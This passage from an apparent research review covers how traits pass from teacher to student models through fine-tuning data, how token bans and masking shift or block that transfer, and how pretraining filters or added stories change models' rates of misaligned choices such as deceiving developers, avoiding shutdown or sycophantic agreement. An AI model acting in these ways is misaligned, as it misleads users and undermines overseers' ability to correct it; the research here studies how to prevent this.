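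This happens because a language model computes the score of token i as

zᵢ = h · wᵢ

where h is the model's final activation vector and wᵢ is a vector belonging to the token. The vectors for "seven" and "eight" point in similar directions, so a change in h that raises the score of "eight" also raises the score of "seven". The teacher's preference for "seven" makes "eight" more probable too, and the student learns the preference from there.

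Transfer stopped almost completely when Madl also masked enough of these neighbours.

| Neighbouring tokens masked as well | Student's probability for the masked word |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Masking equally common but unrelated tokens had no effect. Changing the word's vector so that it no longer resembled its neighbours' vectors brought the probability below 0.001.

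Matching a teacher's full probabilities gives the student more information than ordinary text does, but the extra information isn't essential. The probability reached 0.51 when the student was trained on only the teacher's most probable token at each position. The kind of text matters more. The probability rose by 0.15 on natural text with the word deleted, and reached only 0.017 on lists of numbers.

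Madl's student models acquired the preference even when they came from a separately pretrained model. This weakens an argument by Google DeepMind's researchers, who took the transfer from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash as evidence against subliminal learning because the two models had different starting weights. A signal of the kind Madl describes could still pass between them if they have similar vocabularies.

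Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, was harder to stop. Madl masked words of agreement and correction such as "yes" and "wrong", but the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Masking those words' neighbours lowered this only to 59%, and masking up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted agreement did not remove the sycophancy. The training prompts contained users' factual claims, so the student was learning from relevant situations rather than unrelated data. It learned a way of responding to a claim, which many different words can express.

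### Bans that move the trait

In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) banned tokens while the teacher was generating text. They instructed teachers to love an animal or feel an emotion, then had them continue lists in six formats, such as numbers, punctuation or code. In each format, they found the character that a teacher overused most compared with a neutral model, banned it at that position, and had the teacher generate again.

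A teacher that loved slugs, for example, wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When that was banned, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when that was banned too, it overused 8 as the third digit. After one more ban, nothing stood out from the noise. Across two models, 16 traits and six formats, 131 of the 192 combinations had an overused character before any ban, and in 102 of them a new one appeared after the first ban.

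Under a wider ban that covered all digits, a teacher model with a preference for snails wrote "Snail" over and over. When "snail" was banned, it wrote "snai", and when "sna" was banned, it wrote words like "snill" and "snoo". Kim and Choi compare this to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else.

The bans reduced what a student learned. Kim and Choi trained students on number lists from a teacher that loved ravens and one that loved snails, then measured how far the students' preferences differed. Banning four features left 64% of the transfer, and banning fourteen left 26%. Masking the 12% of tokens where the two teachers diverged most left 14%. Replacing the activations of a few of the teacher's attention heads with a neutral model's cut transfer by about half without banning any tokens.

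These are all shares of a very small effect. Without any ban, the two students' relative odds of naming a raven over a snail differed by only about 2% to 4%. Nief and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removes the visible preference. Kim and Choi trained all the weights, so an effect this small is consistent with that finding.

A ban could block the trait completely when the teacher had acquired it through fine-tuning instead of an instruction. Such a teacher had mostly learned to favour the first fragment of the animal's name, and once Kim and Choi banned that fragment, they found no further sign of the trait in its output. An instructed teacher can draw on the whole concept of the animal, and teachers told to love large, fast animals even wrote larger numbers.

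Banning tokens while the teacher writes also differs from filtering the finished text. The teacher has to write something else in place of a banned token, and the replacement can also reflect the trait. When tokens are masked in a finished dataset, the teacher doesn't replace them, which may be why masking left less of the trait behind than either ban.

### Text about AI in pretraining

The best evidence that filtering can change a trait comes from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, starting their baseline from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other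 intelligent non-human characters. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage and 7.9% in the final one, and the researchers replaced these with other documents from the same collection.

Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and research papers. In one model's documents, the AI behaves well in a high-stakes situation, and in the other's it behaves badly.

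To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. In each, an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents were based only on the article scenarios, so the textbook scenarios are a fairer test of the models trained on those documents.

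| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering had a clear effect, but adding good examples had a much larger one. The unfiltered model only weakly preferred the acceptable action, given that random choice would score 50%, and adding good examples made that preference strong.

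The difference persisted after Tice and colleagues trained all the models to follow instructions and behave safely. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model with bad examples now did better than the unfiltered one. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices compared with 13.2%). The forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved models' rates of misaligned choices back toward their levels before safety training.

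Average scores on seven capability tests fell by one percentage point after filtering and by two to four with the good examples. Each model had only one training run. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers wrote that they don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because models would then be much worse at reasoning about AI. Such models would be less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers.

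The effect of added documents may not reach far beyond scenarios like these. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples and another on as many of the bad ones, then gave both the same reasoning training. The expected difference appeared on Tice and colleagues' scenarios, but it was smaller than in their study. In realistic conversations, both copies generally behaved at least as well as a copy trained without the documents. In tests where the model acts as an agent, all three did about equally well on average. OpenAI did not test filtering, and it added the documents only after pretraining.

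### Why filtering worked there and not in fine-tuning

The successful filter differs from the failed ones in several ways at once.

| Study | Stage | Who wrote the text | What the researchers removed or masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining | Mostly people | Documents about a whole subject |
| Rosser and Lee | Fine-tuning | Mostly models | Documents ranked by influence |
| Google DeepMind | Fine-tuning | Models | Prompts with their answers |
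| Weckbecker and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Models | Lists of numbers, or tokens in them |
| Madl | Fine-tuning | Models | Tokens |
| Kim and Choi | Fine-tuning | Models | Tokens |

The training stage probably matters, because a model in fine-tuning can fall back on what it learned before. Rosser and Lee found some support for this when they repeated two of their tests on a version of OLMo 3 from before the last stage of pretraining, which contains a lot of assistant-like text. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, especially for the habit of validating feelings, but still less well than they expected.

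Who wrote the text may matter as much as the training stage. Web pages come from millions of people with different habits, whereas a fine-tuning set often contains thousands of answers from one or two models. Every answer can then carry a little of the same trait, so removing the worst tenth still leaves the trait in the rest. None of these studies compared human-written with model-written answers to the same prompts, so they can't separate the effect of authorship from that of the training stage.

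Working on tokens instead of documents helps when the trait depends on a few identifiable tokens, as when a model picks up a favourite animal from lists of numbers. It doesn't help with sycophancy, which doesn't depend on a small set of words.

Like the filters for biology and medicine, the filter of Tice and colleagues removed a subject, but it changed a trait of the model as well as the model's knowledge. A model trained on almost no text about AI systems deceiving their developers has less basis for predicting that an AI assistant would do so. This approach is possible only when the trait depends on a subject the developer is willing to remove. For a habit such as flattery, which can appear in a conversation about anything, replacing the answers looks more promising than deleting them, provided the developer can find a model without the habit to write the new ones.
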